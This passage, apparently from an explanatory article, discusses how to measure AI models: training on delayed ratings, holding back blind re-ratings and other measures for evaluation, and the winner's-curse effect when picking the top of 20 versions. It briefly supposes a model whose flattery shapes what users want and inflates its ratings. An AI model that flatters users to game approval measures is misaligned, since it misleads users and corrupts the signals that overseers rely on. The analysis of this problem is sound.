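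Keeping every good measure out of training would have a drawback, though. Anderson and colleagues argue that if training still rewards short-term approval, changes to the product's design will keep working against what the model has learned. A reasonable compromise would be to train on delayed ratings and reserve blind re-ratings, choices that require users to give something up, and other people's judgments for evaluation. The reserved measures should have different weaknesses from those used in training. For example, if flattery has changed what users want, they may both give it higher delayed ratings and be willing to pay for it.

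A measure becomes less informative even if the company uses it only to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and chance typically shifts each one's average score by 0.2 points. The highest-scoring version will beat the average by about 0.37 points through luck alone. The company should test that version again on new users and rely on the second result.
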